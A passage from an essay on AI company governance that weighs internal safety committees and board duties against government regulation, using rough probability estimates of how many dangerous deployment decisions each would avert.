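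Defenders of the structures argue that laws work only if someone inside the company has the duty and power to carry them out. This claim is more convincing, at least while governments know less than developers do about unreleased models. A committee with a veto could act within hours of an incident, while regulators may receive a report days later. Directors who must ignore profit on safety issues can also spend more on safety than the law requires. But law, unlike a company's charter, also applies to competitors.

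The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how governance structure and regulation might combine. In it, the middling structure averted about 5% of the dangerous decisions it was meant to prevent. If better reporting raised the chance that the governing body knows from 0.6 to 0.8, and a stronger lock raised the chance that its authority stands from 0.5 to 0.8, the share averted would rise to about 11%. If regulation also raised the chance that rivals don't undo the action from 0.5 to 0.8, the share would rise to about 18%. These figures are still guesses, and today's state laws are probably too weak to change rivals' behavior that much. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Such a power would do more than those laws, but it would not cover models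 still in testing.
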